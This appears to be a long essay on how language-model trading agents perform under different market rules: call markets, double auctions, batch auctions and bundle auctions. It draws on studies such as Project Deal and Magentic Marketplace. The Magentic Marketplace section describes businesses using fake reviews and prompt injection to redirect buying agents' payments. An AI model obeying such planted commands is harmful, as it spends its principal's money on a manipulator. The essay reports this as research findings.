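| Call market | 88.6% | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% | 2.42 |
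| Posted offers | 66.5% | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% | 1.52 |
| Posted bids | 66.2% | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% | 1.41 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% | 1.91 |

The call market and the continuous double auction produced almost the same number of trades, but the call market realised 17 percentage points more of the surplus. Even 2.42 trades per period could have realised up to 98 per cent of the surplus if the right agents had traded. So the continuous market lost surplus mainly because the wrong agents traded.

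In a call market, an agent only has to name one price, which can be some way off its true value or cost. The exchange handles everything else, including when the agent trades and with whom.

In Chupilkin's continuous market, an agent faces a harder decision with less information than in the call market. Suppose the buyer at 100 arrives first and finds no offers. It can't accept anything or come back later. If it bids 40, only the seller at 30 can accept. If it bids 70, three sellers can, but it may be bidding more than it needs to. As in any continuous double auction, an extramarginal buyer who arrives early can also take the cheapest hour. In the pooled data, buyers also shade their bids more and sellers charge higher markups than in the call market.

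Each agent had only one turn, which made this an unusually restrictive version of a continuous double auction. LiCalzi and colleagues had found that a similar restriction cut the efficiency of random traders from 91 to about 50 per cent. Chupilkin's comparison is good evidence that agents with a single turn do better when the exchange clears the market centrally, but weaker evidence about continuous markets where agents can revise their quotes.

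Random pairing limited the surplus from bilateral bargaining, because a buyer could meet a seller it couldn't profitably trade with, or one that should have traded with someone else. If every profitable pair had traded, the average surplus would have been 101.25, or 84 per cent of the maximum. Gemini's 81 per cent was close to this limit, and Claude's 33 per cent was far below it. With posted prices, several buyers can choose the same cheap seller, but only one can get the hour. Buyers received 84 per cent of the surplus when sellers posted prices and 14 per cent when buyers did, so most of it went to the side that didn't post.

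Results differed as much between models as between market rules. Gemini realised all the possible gains from trade in the call market but barely a third in the continuous one. Claude was the only model to do better in the continuous market. The call market and bilateral bargaining both require an agent to quote without seeing the other side's price. Gemini did extremely well in both and Claude did poorly, plausibly because Gemini's sealed quotes stayed close to its true value or cost, while Claude's included too large a margin to overlap with the other side's. In the continuous market, Claude could see a profitable offer and accept it.

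An operator who tested agents under only one of these rules could easily pick the wrong model or the wrong market. The call market was the safest on average, and three of the four models realised more than 90 per cent there. But these results come from one small set of values and costs, and providers have since released newer versions of all four models.

### Knowing what other traders will pay

Traders in a double auction normally know only their own value or cost. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, trade more efficiently when they know everyone's values and costs and can therefore work out the equilibrium price.

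One experiment used 30 small call markets, each with three buyers and three sellers. Each agent submitted one quote in a single round. The exchange rejected any quote that broke the no-loss constraint, and each matched buyer and seller traded at the midpoint of their two quotes.

Each market ran under three levels of disclosure. At the lowest, an agent knew only its own number. With *coarse* disclosure, it also saw the buyers ranked by value and the sellers ranked by cost, but no figures. With *full* disclosure, it saw every value and cost. Going from coarse to full disclosure reduced efficiency for nine of the ten models. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the exception. The results for five of the nine were:

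| | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The rankings still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but some pairs didn't trade because the bid was below the ask. Erdogan and colleagues calculated what the surplus would have been if every profitable pair formed by the rankings had traded, regardless of the prices offered. For every model, it was above 99 per cent of the maximum. Under full disclosure, sellers in all ten models set their asks further above their costs, and buyers in nine of the ten set their bids further below their values.

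Suppose a buyer values a good at 100 and a seller's cost is 30. If both know these numbers, the buyer might bid 40, because the seller would profit from any price above 30. The seller might ask 90, because the buyer would profit from any price below 100. They then don't trade, and they lose a surplus of 70.

Game theory doesn't give them a way to avoid this. If both quote 50, neither can gain by changing its quote, because a less generous one would prevent the trade and a more generous one would only worsen its price. The same is true if both quote any other price between 30 and 100. Each of these pairs is a Nash equilibrium, and so is a bid of 30 against an ask of 100, which produces no trade. The agents have to settle on the same equilibrium without communicating, and each prefers a different one.

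An agent that knows only its own value or cost is less tempted to try for nearly the whole gain from trade. A buyer that doesn't know the seller's cost can't tell whether a bid of 40 would get a good price or be rejected, so it has a reason to bid higher. It loses that reason when both sides' numbers are disclosed.

This explanation fits the differences between markets. Erdogan and colleagues grouped the markets by the gain on the last efficient trade. When that gain was between 35 and 50, full disclosure reduced efficiency for nine models and did not change it for Claude Sonnet 5. When it was between 2 and 8, full disclosure increased the number of trades for several models, including GPT-6 Sol. If the buyer's value is 70 and the seller's cost is 65, ordinary shading can easily prevent a trade, and knowing that the price has to be between those two numbers helps both sides.

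The auction gave agents only one chance to trade, which probably made the problem worse. In a related experiment, one buyer and one seller took turns to make offers. With four messages between them, full disclosure raised the share of GPT-5.1's negotiations that ended in a deal from 70 to 93 per cent. With six messages, it raised Grok 4.7's share from 80 to 100 per cent. Full disclosure therefore seems to help agents reach a deal when they can respond to each other, even though it blocked trades in the one-shot auction. The deals were often lopsided, though. With six messages and full disclosure, Grok sellers that made the first offer took nearly 99 per cent of the gain.

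A further test gave one side the exact figures and the other side the rankings. In all four models, the informed side received a larger share of the surplus than under coarse disclosure. An agent therefore has a reason to find out what others will pay, even if everyone loses when both sides know.

Pairing different models didn't remove the effect. But the models ran with low reasoning effort, and the experiment's confidence intervals reflect differences between markets, not how much a model's answer varies when it faces the same market again.

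The cluster's operator doesn't know the agents' values, but it might reveal them by accident. It could publish all the bids after each auction to show that it hasn't cheated under McAfee's rules. If agents bid honestly and return the next evening with similar jobs, everyone can infer from the earlier bids what an hour is worth to the others. This shouldn't matter in McAfee's auction, which is strategy-proof for agents with one unit to trade. In an ordinary call market, the operator would do better to publish only prices or let an outside auditor check the bids.

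### Comparing the models with random traders

Whether language models trade better than random traders seems to depend heavily on how many chances each trader gets. In Chupilkin's bilateral bargaining, if sellers ask at most 100, constrained random traders would realise 18 per cent of the surplus on average, which we can calculate from the probability that two random quotes meet. The language models realised 56 per cent, and even Claude realised 33 per cent.

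If the market instead keeps picking pairs of random traders until no profitable pair remains, the same eight traders realise about 95 per cent, or 97 per cent if sellers can ask up to 200. A language model's advantage is that it can make a sensible quote on its first attempt.

In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) simulated a double auction in which ten households with solar panels sold electricity to ten others. The auction was a call market that cleared once per round for 100 rounds. The grid buys electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and sells it at 20, so both sides gain from any price in between. Some traders quoted random prices within that range, so no trade could leave them worse off than dealing with the grid. The others were copies of GPT-5 mini, or a simple learning program that tries different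 prices and increasingly repeats those that have earned the most.

GPT-5 mini traded more electricity than the random traders throughout. It also traded more than the learning program for about 40 rounds, and then the two were level. The random traders did poorly because of the design. With ten bids and ten asks drawn from the same range, the number of trades equals the number of bids among the ten highest quotes, which is five on average. If all households trade equal amounts, random traders therefore realise half of the surplus. More rounds don't change this, because random traders get only one quote per round.

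This market also leaves out the hardest part of allocation, which is getting the right traders to trade. All buyers have the same alternative to trading in it, as do all sellers, so it doesn't matter who trades with whom. The experiment shows only that GPT-5 mini is better at making quotes overlap. The higher volume didn't benefit everyone equally, because the rise in price from about 14 to 18 cents shifted gains from buyers to sellers.

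Other studies use different baselines. *BLAST* (2026), in which agents trade rights to use radio spectrum, compared language models with a fixed rule of thumb instead of random bids. In second-price auctions, the language models realised 64.9 per cent of the surplus in one scenario and 71 per cent in the other, while the rule realised 55.4 and 75 per cent. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated an asset market and found that prices moved closer to the asset's true worth as language models replaced more of the random traders. But the random traders had no private values and traded arbitrary amounts, so the result applies to prices and not to surplus.

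None of these comparisons uses the setting of the 1993 result, a continuous double auction in which traders can keep quoting, so we have to compare separate experiments. Random traders realised 95.7 per cent in the simulations by Niu and colleagues, with ten buyers and ten sellers, while GPT-5.4 mini peaked at 91 per cent and GPT-5.4 at 67 per cent. This comparison is only suggestive, because the values, quoting rules and time allowed all differed. Struski and colleagues have published their code, and running constrained random traders in their market for the same 300 turns would be a much better test.

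### How a strategic trader can do worse than a random one

A random trader never waits for a better price. In the earlier example, the buyer has a value of $3.25 and the standing ask is $2.50. A random bid between zero and $3.25 is high enough to accept that ask 23 per cent of the time. If the 300 turns are shared equally among the 22 agents, each gets about 14. The random buyer would have about a 97 per cent chance of accepting the ask within 14 turns if the ask stayed where it was. A buyer that raises the standing bid by a cent each time could use all 14 turns without trading.

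One-cent bidding also removes the advantage that random quotes give to the traders with the most to gain. When a buyer with value $3.25 and one with value $2.25 both raise the bid one cent at a time, their quotes look the same, and the unit goes to whichever of them holds the highest bid when a seller accepts. This would explain why GPT-5.4's trades were worth so little more than a random selection. A market of one-cent bidders therefore also loses more by closing early than a market of random bidders, whose most valuable trades tend to come first.

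Strategic behaviour reduces the surplus here because buyers and sellers each gain by waiting for someone else to concede on price. If they all wait, they can all end up worse off than if they had bid at random within their limits. The same conflict prevents trades when agents know each other's values. Knowing those values can't make a random bidder demand more, because it ignores them.

Experience can also mislead a trader. Lotfi and colleagues ran a market divided equally among agents using the learning program, random traders and GPT-5 mini. After the learning program had settled on profitable prices, they raised both of the grid's prices by 7 cents. The program kept quoting prices that had worked before, and it now did worse than the random traders, which drew their prices from the new range. GPT-5 mini's results hardly changed, because its prompt contained the new prices and it adjusted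 its bids to them.

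## Markets that mix strong and weak traders

Most of the experiments with language models filled each market with copies of one model, so no trader faced a much stronger opponent. In an open market, a cheap model may have to bargain with an expensive one, or a person may have to trade against a program that reacts in milliseconds. The weaker trader can do badly even if the market is perfectly efficient.

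### The same trades at different prices

In the cluster's efficient allocation, the buyers with values of 100, 90 and 70 get their hours from the sellers with costs of 30, 45 and 65. These three trades create a surplus of 120 at any prices. Suppose each pair negotiates separately, and one side is much better at it:

| | Prices | Buyers' gain | Sellers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller gets 1 more than its cost | 31, 46, 66 | 117 | 3 |
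| Everyone trades at the call market's price | 67.50 | 57.50 | 62.50 |
| Each buyer pays 1 less than its value | 99, 89, 69 | 3 | 117 |

Efficiency is 100 per cent in every row. Nobody trades at a loss either, so a program that enforces the no-loss constraint wouldn't detect a problem.

A very uneven division can reduce the surplus later. If the seller at 30 gains only 1 each evening, its principal may decide the agent isn't worth running. Without that seller, the others can achieve at most 80.

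One side of a market can do much better than the other even when prices are close to equilibrium. *The Competitive Market Paradox* (Gjerstad, 2006) describes double auctions between people and automated traders. Gjerstad varied how quickly the automated traders made their bids and asks. Buyers and sellers often fared very differently, although prices varied little and the markets were approximately efficient.

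### A tournament won by waiting

In March 1990 the Santa Fe Institute began a series of double-auction tournaments for computer programs, offering $10,000 in prizes divided according to trading profits. Rust, Miller and Palmer (1994), in *Characterizing effective trading strategies*, compared the 30 programs that competed in 1990 and 1991. Some used statistics to predict prices and others used elaborate learning algorithms, but a simple rule of thumb by Todd Kaplan significantly outperformed them.

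Kaplan's program lets the other traders haggle and then takes one of their offers. Posada and López-Paredes (2008), in *How to Choose the Bidding Strategy in Continuous Double Auctions*, set out the rule. A buyer stays silent until one of these conditions holds, and then accepts the best ask:

1. The ask is below the lowest price of the previous period.
2. The ask is below the highest price of the previous period, the gap between the best bid and the ask is at most a few per cent of the ask, and the buyer would make at least a small profit.
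3. The period is almost over.

Suppose the cluster's prices yesterday were 60, 69 and 80, and the buyer at 100 follows this rule with a maximum gap of 2.5 per cent. It accepts an ask of 59 immediately. If the best ask is 75 and the best bid is 60, it waits until other traders have improved their quotes to, say, a bid of 71 and an ask of 72, and then buys at 72. The buyer did not have to help narrow the gap, and some of the traders who did may have revealed how much they were willing to concede.

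Unlike GPT-5.4 in the repeat of Smith's experiment, Kaplan's program knows the deadline and stops waiting shortly before it.

A few such traders do little harm to efficiency. In a 1992 working paper on the tournament, Miller, Palmer and Rust reported that the mixed group of programs typically achieved nearly 100 per cent efficiency. Posada and López-Paredes simulated markets of ten buyers and ten sellers who used Kaplan's rule, ZIP, or a rule called GD, which estimates from recent quotes how likely each price is to succeed. Kaplan's rule earned the most in every mixture. But efficiency fell once more than half of the traders used it, and approached zero as their share approached 100 per cent, because when everyone waits for an offer, there is none to accept.

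Traders who wait can also capture much of the gains from trade. In one simulated market, ten Kaplan buyers faced ten GD sellers. Every buyer valued the good at exactly the equilibrium price of 210, so in theory the buyers should have gained nothing. Instead, prices stayed far from equilibrium and the buyers earned more than the sellers.

When unsuccessful traders switched to whichever rule had earned the highest average profit, most of the market ended up waiting and efficiency fell. When each trader instead used its own past trades to estimate what the other rules would have earned, the waiting traders stayed in the minority and efficiency rose. Principals who choose an agent from a ranking of past profits may well make the same mistake as the traders who copied the most profitable rule, because the ranking shows how an agent did when few others used it, which is a poor guide to how it will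 do when everyone uses it.

### Programs against people

*Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) reports what IBM researchers described as the first laboratory double auctions between people and trading programs. The programs, which used extended versions of the ZIP and GD trading strategies, consistently gained significantly more than the people. This surprised the researchers, because markets with only people or only programs had come close to perfect efficiency. Prices in the mixed markets also stayed far from equilibrium, whereas they had converged in both kinds of unmixed market.

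Random traders have the same problem. Posada and López-Paredes note that such traders earned little in earlier simulations when they competed with ZIP or GD traders. One in five random bids from the buyer at 100 is above 80, so a seller that can afford to wait will often get a very good price. In Gode and Sunder's markets, random traders met only other random traders, so buyers and sellers both made these mistakes. Their result is therefore weak evidence that a lone random bidder would do well in a market of good traders.

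Later experiments made the programs' lead over people look less general. *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems* (2011), a review for the UK government's Foresight project, attributes the lead mainly to speed and possibly to the artificial design of the experiments. The earlier experiments had given traders all their orders at once. When new orders arrived gradually, as they do in real markets, the programs were no longer clearly better. Slowing the programs to human speed also changed how the market behaved, but there was too little data to say how reliably.

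*Human-Agent Auction Interactions* (De Luca and Cliff, 2011) reported that a newer strategy called Adaptive-Aggressive dominated in markets with human traders. *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets* (Cliff, 2019) analysed more than 3.4 million simulated sessions and found that simpler strategies routinely beat Adaptive-Aggressive when supply and demand kept changing. An operator therefore can't permanently classify traders as strong or weak, because their ranking can change with market conditions.

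Unlike all these programs, language models can follow instructions in ordinary language and negotiate without a fixed protocol, but this doesn't necessarily make them better bargainers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical programs in the same bargaining games. The statistical programs gained the most. They made aggressive proposals, which the other players often rejected. The language models and the people achieved similar totals within their own groups, but the models made more concessions, which other models usually accepted. Conceding often may do little harm among similar models but hurt a model that faces a program that never concedes.

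### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when a strong language model bargains with a weaker one over real goods. Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then posted offers and haggled in the company's messaging system for a week without consulting anyone.

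The agents found their own trading partners instead of using a double auction, and each pair agreed on its own price, so bargaining skill could make a large difference.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time, represented every participant. In the other two, each participant had a 50 per cent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and the employees later met to exchange the goods. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

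| What changed when Opus replaced Haiku | Estimated difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, with Opus selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, with Opus buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. By the usual 5 per cent standard, every difference is statistically significant except the one in the chance of a sale.

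Adding the two price effects gives a gap of $5.13 between a sale by Opus to Haiku and a sale by Haiku to Opus, or about a quarter of the average price of about $20 across all four markets. The gap was much wider for some items. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was, with the same two people as buyer and seller.

The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

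With only 28 people, that comparison could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus. But participants saw their results from all four markets side by side before ranking them. An ordinary customer would see only one result, and so would have even less chance of discovering that another agent would have got $65 for the bike.

It is also unclear how far the results apply elsewhere, because the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues for small sums in a market that Anthropic hadn't tried to make competitive. The price estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. The price gaps didn't reduce the total surplus, but Haiku completed fewer deals, which could have reduced it if nobody else made the trades Haiku missed.

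### The person behind the agent

Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't help in Project Deal. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't pay significantly less.

Instructions still matter. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for buying and selling agents, paired the agents in different combinations, and compared the results with negotiations between people. Outcomes varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people did. They depended on who had written the instructions, often more than on the information or code that the agents shared.

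The writers' gender and personality helped predict the results, although the agents knew neither. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those in negotiations between people, so a good negotiator isn't necessarily good at instructing an agent. The study calls this separate skill "machine fluency".

The two studies measured different things. In Project Deal, Claude briefly interviewed participants about what they wanted, and the study sorted them by whether they had asked for aggressive bargaining. In the Booth study, people wrote the instructions themselves, so they had many more ways to leave out or misstate what they wanted. If this explains the difference in results, giving everyone the same model wouldn't make the market equal, but a good interview might help more than advice on tactics.

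### Buying agents that take the first offer

An agent can also lose by choosing the wrong trading partner. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for one of their proposals. Each customer needed certain items and amenities, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating. A purchase that lacked even one was worth nothing to the customer, who still had to pay.

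Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents through their descriptions. They claimed fake awards, invented reviews or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used *prompt injection*, hiding commands to the agent in text that it reads as information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although a strong prompt injection worked on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, prompt injections often redirected every payment to the manipulative business.

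Agents that resisted manipulation did not necessarily compare proposals carefully. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. Sonnet 4.5 had one of the strongest biases, and in some conditions it never chose a later proposal. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the first proposal, although the advantage was smaller in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent.

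Accepting the first proposal leaves customers worse off when a later one is better, though it is sensible if all the proposals are equally good. It also gives businesses more reason to answer quickly than to improve what they offer. A related experiment suggests that the loss to customers can be large. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose early proposals they then accepted.

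These figures count only the customers' gains, so they combine two kinds of loss. If a customer overpays for the right meal, the restaurant gains what the customer loses, but if the customer buys a meal it can't use, nobody gets the value of the right meal.

The models in this study all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. An exchange that sells identical hours of processor time can avoid much of the problem by letting agents send only prices. Agents then can't hide a command or a fake review in a description, and the exchange compares the offers. This is harder to do for restaurants and contractors, which differ in more than price.

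### Removing the advantage of speed

Fast traders have a particular advantage in a continuous double auction. Suppose the seller at 45 has posted an ask of 68 when a neighbouring cluster breaks down and buyers become willing to pay 95. The seller wants to withdraw its ask, and every buyer wants to accept it. Whoever reaches the exchange first succeeds, even if only by a millionth of a second.

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in 2015 that this drives trading firms into a wasteful race for speed. As Aldridge explains, a firm that doesn't invest in speed loses money whenever its quotes are out of date, so every firm invests and none gains a lasting advantage. Ordinary investors bear the cost, because firms offer them worse prices to make up for the risk of trading at outdated quotes. Messages from the London Stock Exchange show that these races are frequent, last microseconds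 and account for a substantial share of trading.

Their remedy is the *frequent batch auction*, a single-price call market repeated at short intervals, so that all orders arriving within an interval count as simultaneous. If traders at that price want more than is available, they share it in proportion to their order sizes. In the example, the seller has until the end of the interval to withdraw its ask. If it doesn't react in time, the buyers have to outbid each other for the hour, which pushes the price up towards 95.

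The interval between auctions has to suit the traders. A fraction of a second is enough for stock-trading programs, but a language model may need many seconds to read the news and revise a bid. The cluster could probably hold an auction every few minutes without much harm, because nobody who wants an hour of processing needs it to start within the next second.

Taiwan's stock exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020. According to Aldridge, prices became more accurate and trading became easier, mostly in the shares of small and medium-sized companies. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more.

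Charging everyone in a batch the same price also limits how much a skilled negotiator can take. At any price in the cluster's equilibrium band of 65 to 70, the buyers together gain between 50 and 65 out of 120, whereas they could gain anything from 0 to 120 if each pair set its own price. A weak agent gets the same price as a strong one on its side of the market, so an operator that can't judge its agents' bargaining skill has good reason to prefer this format.

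Agents that reason better can still gain more in a batch auction. Suppose the price is 80 early in the evening and usually falls to 60 after midnight. Two agents have the same information and plenty of time to use it. Each values an hour at 90, and both jobs can wait until morning. One agent buys immediately and gains 10. The other works out the pattern from past prices, bids after midnight and gains 30.

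Batching may even increase the advantage of a model that reasons slowly but well, because it no longer loses trades while it reasons. McAfee's rules wouldn't remove this advantage, because a trader still has to decide which auction to enter. The operator could help weaker agents find the pattern in prices by publishing a forecast or past prices for each hour of the evening, though each agent would still have to determine whether its job can wait.

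## Bundles, uncertain values and harms to outsiders

The near-perfect efficiency of simple double auctions depends on three conditions: each unit is worth something by itself, each trader knows what it is worth, and a trade affects only the buyer and the seller. The cluster market has met all three so far because its numbers were chosen that way, but a real computing job may meet none of them. It may need memory as well as a processor, its owner may not know what the result will be worth, and it may slow other people's work.

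### Winning half of what a job needs

Suppose an agent has a job that needs a processor hour and a block of memory. Together they are worth 100 to the agent, and either alone is worth nothing. An exchange sells the hour first and then the memory, each in a second-price auction, and the sellers lose nothing by selling. One rival wants only the hour and values it at 40, and another wants only the memory and values it at 120.

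The agent expects the memory to cost about 30, so it bids 70 for the hour, wins and pays 40. It then bids 100 for the memory and loses. It now has an hour it can't use, and the rival who would have gained 40 from that hour doesn't get it. The surplus is 120 instead of 160.

Economists call this the *exposure problem*. If the second rival valued the memory at 70, the agent would win both auctions but pay 110 for a pair worth 100. Buying the memory would still be sensible because the agent would already have spent 40 on the hour. Bidding cautiously can also reduce the surplus. If the rivals value the hour at 40 and the memory at 30, the agent should get both units, but if it bids only 35 for the hour, the rivals win and the surplus is 70 instead of 100.

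The no-loss constraint can't prevent these mistakes, because the agent has no fixed value to compare its bid with. The hour is worth 100 minus the price of the memory, or nothing if the memory costs more than 100, and the agent has to bid before it knows that price.

Sometimes no price can match demand to supply, even if a planner knows everything. Suppose two identical hours are for sale. One agent needs both for a job worth 100, and another needs just one for a job worth 60. Below a price of 50 per hour, the agents want three hours in total. Between 50 and 60 they want one, and above 60 they want none. The best allocation gives both hours to the first agent, but the agents don't want exactly two hours at any price, so this market has no competitive equilibrium.

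### Bids for whole bundles

A *combinatorial auction* lets an agent bid 100 for the hour and the memory together, so that it gets both or neither. The exchange searches for the set of compatible bids with the highest total. In the first example, it compares the bid of 100 for the pair with separate bids of 40 and 120 for the two units, so the agent loses and pays nothing.

Choosing which bundle bids to accept is much harder to compute than clearing an ordinary call market, where the exchange only has to sort two lists. With 20 bundle bids there are about a million ways to accept some and reject the rest, and with 100 there are more than 10³⁰. Good software can rule out most of these without checking them, but no known method is fast in every case. *CvxCluster* (2026) describes a scheduler, not an auction, but placing jobs that need processors, memory and graphics chips involves a similar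 calculation. With 100,000 tasks, an exact method ran out of memory, while a method guided by internal prices for each type of machine took 17.7 seconds.

Bidding on bundles is also more work for bidders, because ten resources can form 1,023 bundles and an agent may have to work out what many of them are worth. Aldridge argues that AI agents can easily report how much weight they give to a few features, but not a full ranking of everything they might receive.

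An exchange can save time by accepting an approximately optimal allocation, but bidders can then do worse by bidding honestly than by misreporting their values. The standard way to protect honest bidders is the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) mechanism, which extends the second-price auction to bundles by charging each bidder for the loss its bid causes the others. This protection depends on the exchange finding the best allocation.

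Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, used simulations of agents that buy AI services to study when a fast rule can do this. The rule finds the best allocation if the sets of resources that any two services need are either separate or nested, as when one service needs processors and memory and another needs only the memory. It can fail if the sets partly overlap, for example if the second service needs memory and network capacity. With one such overlap, the rule missed the best allocation in 14.7 per cent of rounds under heavy load, and honest bidding was no longer safe where this happened.

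Their remedy was an intermediary that packages the overlapping resources and sells them as one product. This restored exact clearing, but the market accepted fewer tasks. The market was also more complex than posted prices and did not always outperform them. It beat simple posted prices at medium load, but did worse than posted prices that responded to demand in four of six heavy-load settings.

### Computing markets in practice

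Some earlier computing markets largely avoided the bundle problem. *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) sold idle time on a network of workstations through sealed second-price auctions, and a program's funding acted as its priority. The test jobs were simulations that ran on many machines at once, so losing one machine would probably slow a job down without making the others useless.

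In *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (1993), Wellman built a system that computes a competitive equilibrium from the quantities that programs demand at each price. He applied it to moving several goods through a shared network and found that careful design on economic principles could produce an efficient allocation. But the method needs an equilibrium to exist, and the example with two hours has none.

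Google's internal auction dealt with bundles directly. Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, describe how engineering teams bid for long-term shares of its computers. (The experiment itself dates from the late 2000s.) A processor is of little use to a team without memory, disk and network capacity in the same place, although the team may not care which place. They rejected VCG because it is generally too slow to compute and doesn't give everyone the same price per unit. Instead, they used a clock auction:

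1. Each team lists the bundles it would be equally happy with and the most it would pay for any one of them.
2. Each resource in each location starts at a minimum price based on how heavily people already use it.
3. A program acting for each team requests the cheapest bundle on its list, or drops out if even that costs too much.
4. The exchange raises the price of every resource that is in excess demand, and repeats the previous step until none is.

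Each team's program requests only whole bundles, so no team can end up with processors but no memory. An auction with about 100 bidders and 100 resources took a few minutes to compute. In the preliminary results, teams moved from crowded locations to emptier ones, though some paid large premiums to stay. Stokely and colleagues took these premiums as evidence of how much the cost of moving a job varied between teams, which an operator would have found hard to discover by asking.

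The clock is fast partly because it doesn't search for the allocation with the highest surplus. In the example with two hours, it raises the price until the agent that needs both drops out just above 50. The other agent then buys one hour, the other hour stays unsold, and the surplus is 60 instead of 100. The clock may also never stop if some bidders want to sell one kind of resource while buying another, though Stokely and colleagues considered the known examples of this contrived.

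### A market for AI requests

Markets in which AI agents buy their own computing time are mostly still proposals. *The Agent Economy* (2026), for instance, suggests that agents use their own digital wallets to bid for graphics chips. In *Inference Auctions*, Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested an auction that decides whose request a language model processes first when too many arrive at once. They ran it on a real server but invented the bidders' values.

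Here the requests depend on one another because many begin with the same text, such as a long document that several users are asking about. The server can reuse its work on the shared text if it handles those requests together, so the auction keeps them in groups and uses the bids only to order the groups and the requests within them. The group with the highest average bid goes first. If one request in a group of three has a bid of 90 and the other two have bids of zero, the average is 30 and the whole group waits behind a single request with a bid of 40.

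This raised the total value users got from their places in the queue by 12 to 18.6 per cent compared with an order that ignored bids, with almost no change in speed. These figures are for urgency spread randomly across requests. When it was concentrated in particular groups, the gain was as high as 100 per cent.

The auction uses VCG charges, so honest bidding is best in any single round, but an agent with a fixed budget may run out of money too early if it bids honestly every time. Harris and colleagues designed a bidding program that multiplies every value by the same factor and lowers the factor when it is spending too fast. Different agents end up with different factors, which can put their requests in the wrong order, and average welfare fell by about 10 per cent. An operator can expect this kind of uneven shading from a mix of agents, though here it comes from limited budgets rather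 than attempts to lower the price.

### When nobody knows the value

An agent that knows which resources it needs may still misjudge what they are worth. Suppose an hour is worth 60 to each of five agents, but they estimate its value at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. If each bids its estimate in a second-price auction, the winner pays 70 and loses 10. The estimates are right on average, but the auction selects the most optimistic one. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. In a second-price auction, an agent can safely bid a value it knows, but not an estimate that other bidders' information could improve.

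Values become even less certain when traders buy to resell, because what they should pay then depends on what others will pay later. Laboratory experiments on such trading use an asset whose *fundamental value*, the worth of the payments it brings its owner, is easy to calculate. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), language models trade a share that pays 0.4 or 1 each round with equal probability, so 0.7 on average. Cash earns 5 per cent interest each round, and after 30 rounds the experimenters buy back every share for 14. Since 14 in cash also earns 0.7 a round, a share is worth 14 throughout.

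Someone who pays 28 for a share earns half the return of cash and eventually loses 14, unless she sells the share first. A *bubble* is when prices rise far above fundamental value. Henning and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams, which found bubbles and crashes among human traders even when they had perfect information. Smith's classroom markets had converged well, but this study helped show that a similar market can go badly wrong when traders can resell.

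The no-loss constraint does not protect against a bubble, because a buyer who pays 28 and expects to resell at 35 believes she is obeying it.

### Do language models produce bubbles?

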